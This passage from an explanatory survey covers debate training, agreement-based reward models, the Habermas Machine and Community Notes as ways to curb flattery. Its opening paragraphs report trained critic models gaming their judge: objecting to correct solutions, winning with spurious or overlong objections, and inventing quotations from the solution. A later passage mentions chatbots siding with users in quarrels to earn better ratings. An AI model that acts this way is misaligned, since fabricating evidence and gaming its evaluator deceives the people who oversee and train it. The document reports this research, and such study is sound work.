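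This success depended on keeping the critic's objections short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, regardless of the solution. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even then, the critic got more reward whenever the judge rejected a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object to small ambiguities anyway. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often missed this. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

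Kenton and colleagues believe that current models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised the solver's accuracy but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections. They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critic. The model exploited the judge faster than it did when the judge saw only one. A second text helped in the reading experiment, but there it always defended a different answer, whereas two attempts at the same problem may contain the same error or trick.

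### When debate helps the judge

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence from human judges is encouraging but less certain than it looks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments without being trained for the task. In the main comparison, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after they questioned a single consultant.

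The debate group started almost nine points below 50 percent on a question with two possible answers, so a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have produced more than half of the observed gain. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people ended up right, which isn't clearly better than guessing. In another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. That change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two groups together suggest that people did learn something. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of disputed factual claims, also found that debate beat consultancy, with human judges reaching 70.1 percent accuracy.

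AI judges benefited less in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Developers would normally train against AI judges because people are too slow, so these results are more relevant to training.

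It is still unsettled whether truth has a natural advantage in an argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7 percent. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

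None of these experiments involved selling. A shop could train its assistant against a critic that has the same product sheet and can point out that the sheet doesn't mention noise cancelling. But under Kenton and colleagues' reward, the critic would also gain from talking customers out of headphones that suit them, and customers who can't check the assistant's claims can't check the critic's either. It would be safer to let both sides quote the product sheet and have software verify the quotations than to rely on the argument alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may struggle more to see through flattery and plausible arguments on subjective questions than in mathematics.

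### Predicting agreement in a divided group

A model that flatters one side of a dispute will usually annoy the other, so developers can discourage flattery by rewarding statements that people on both sides accept. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) worked with 3,211 people in Britain, divided into 746 small groups. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then used these opinions to write statements that the group might endorse.

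The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's written opinion. To choose among sixteen candidate statements, the system predicted each member's agreement, $u_i$, and combined the $n$ predictions into a group score, $W_\alpha$, defined by

$$W_\alpha^{\,1-\alpha} = \frac{u_1^{\,1-\alpha} + u_2^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}$$

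The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula is undefined and the score is the geometric mean instead. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the lowest in the group. Suppose three people would rate one statement 7, 7 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average (5.0 against 4.7), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4.6 against 3.7) and the higher minimum.

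In practice, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to people's ratings, possibly because the candidate statements were too similar. Bakker and colleagues used the ordinary average in their main tests. Groups preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without this training in more than 70 percent of comparisons. When members had disagreed at the start, everyone at least mildly agreed with a statement in 40.8 percent of cases.

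The system used predicted agreement to choose the best of sixteen statements, not to train the model that wrote them. That model was trained only to imitate statements that people had rated as high quality. Choosing from sixteen statements puts much less pressure on a reward model than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would, so these results can't show what happens when a model has more opportunity to exploit the predictions.

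### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind developed this system into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The reward model now predicts how each member would rank the sixteen candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. Members read the leading statements and privately criticise the group's favourite, and the machine then writes revised versions.

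The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator, trained that person, and paid a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after adjustment for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so we can't infer that the machine would beat a professional. Neither side got to revise its statement in this comparison. In other tests, people preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 percent of the time.

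Deliberation also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of group members for and against a proposal. This gap grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not increase in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. It did increase in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

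More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement if the minority just gives in. The voting rule does little to protect them, because if three of five members prefer one statement to every alternative, the Schulze method chooses it, however much the other two dislike it. To see how the minority fared, the researchers placed each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, and estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the position of the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the private criticism seems to have helped them.

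This measures whether a statement moved towards the minority's position, not whether it included their reasons. Outside readers saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. People's own opinions also shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, than towards the minority, which grew in 20 to 26 percent.

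### Agreement through vagueness

A political statement can win agreement from both sides by saying very little. Nobody would object to "We should take road safety seriously", for example, so a system that selects for endorsement is likely to produce sentences like it.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Outside readers judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the process. Those members rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than the others, although they rated the quality of the statements about the same. If the statements had been platitudes, both sets of members should have agreed with them equally. Similarly, Tessler and colleagues found that groups preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored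 them.

These results show that the statements were specific to the group, but not that they committed the group to anything. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine and one wanted to lower them to reduce pollution and deaths. According to the statement, current limits were appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and drivers should learn more about fuel efficiency and pollution. This is a definite position, but it replaces the lower limits one person wanted with a sentence about educating drivers.

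Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their statements, and that better writing may be part of the reason. A direct test of vagueness would be to ask members of each side separately what policy the statement supports. If both sides endorsed it but thought it supported different policies, they would not have agreed on a policy.

Neither system checks facts. If everyone in a group believes the same false statistic, repeating it will raise everyone's predicted agreement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

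### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to factual claims. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A note needs support from people who usually disagree. In simplified form, the system explains user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint, $f_n$ is the note's slant, and $i_n$, the intercept, is the part of the note's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint. Suppose 80 left-leaning users have $f_u = -1$ and 20 right-leaning users have $f_u = 1$. If the left-leaning users rate a note 0.9 and the right-leaning users rate it 0.3, its average is 0.78 but its intercept is 0.60. A note that both groups rate 0.65 ranks higher because its intercept is 0.65, even though its average is lower.

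*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training AI writers on this signal. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, and the reward would be the intercept calculated from those predictions. The paper also suggests rewarding novelty, which might stop every note from sounding the same. It reports no results from such training.

AI writers can already win this kind of approval. In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning users all rated AI-written notes more favourably than human ones. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among neutral users, although it was small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. The test measured only users' ratings, so it doesn't show how training the AI writer to raise those ratings would affect the notes' accuracy.

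Such training should discourage partisan flattery, because pleasing only one side no longer earns a reward. But it could teach a writer to leave out a true and important fact that one side dislikes, and it wouldn't discourage a false claim that both sides find plausible. A developer would still need to check the notes against their sources.

The same principle could apply to personal advice. Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel get better ratings, partly because the other person has no say. If both people had to find the advice fair, telling the user they had done nothing wrong would no longer be an easy way to get a high score. A developer could begin with volunteers who agree to show the advice to each other, since most users wouldn't want a chatbot to contact the person they are complaining about.
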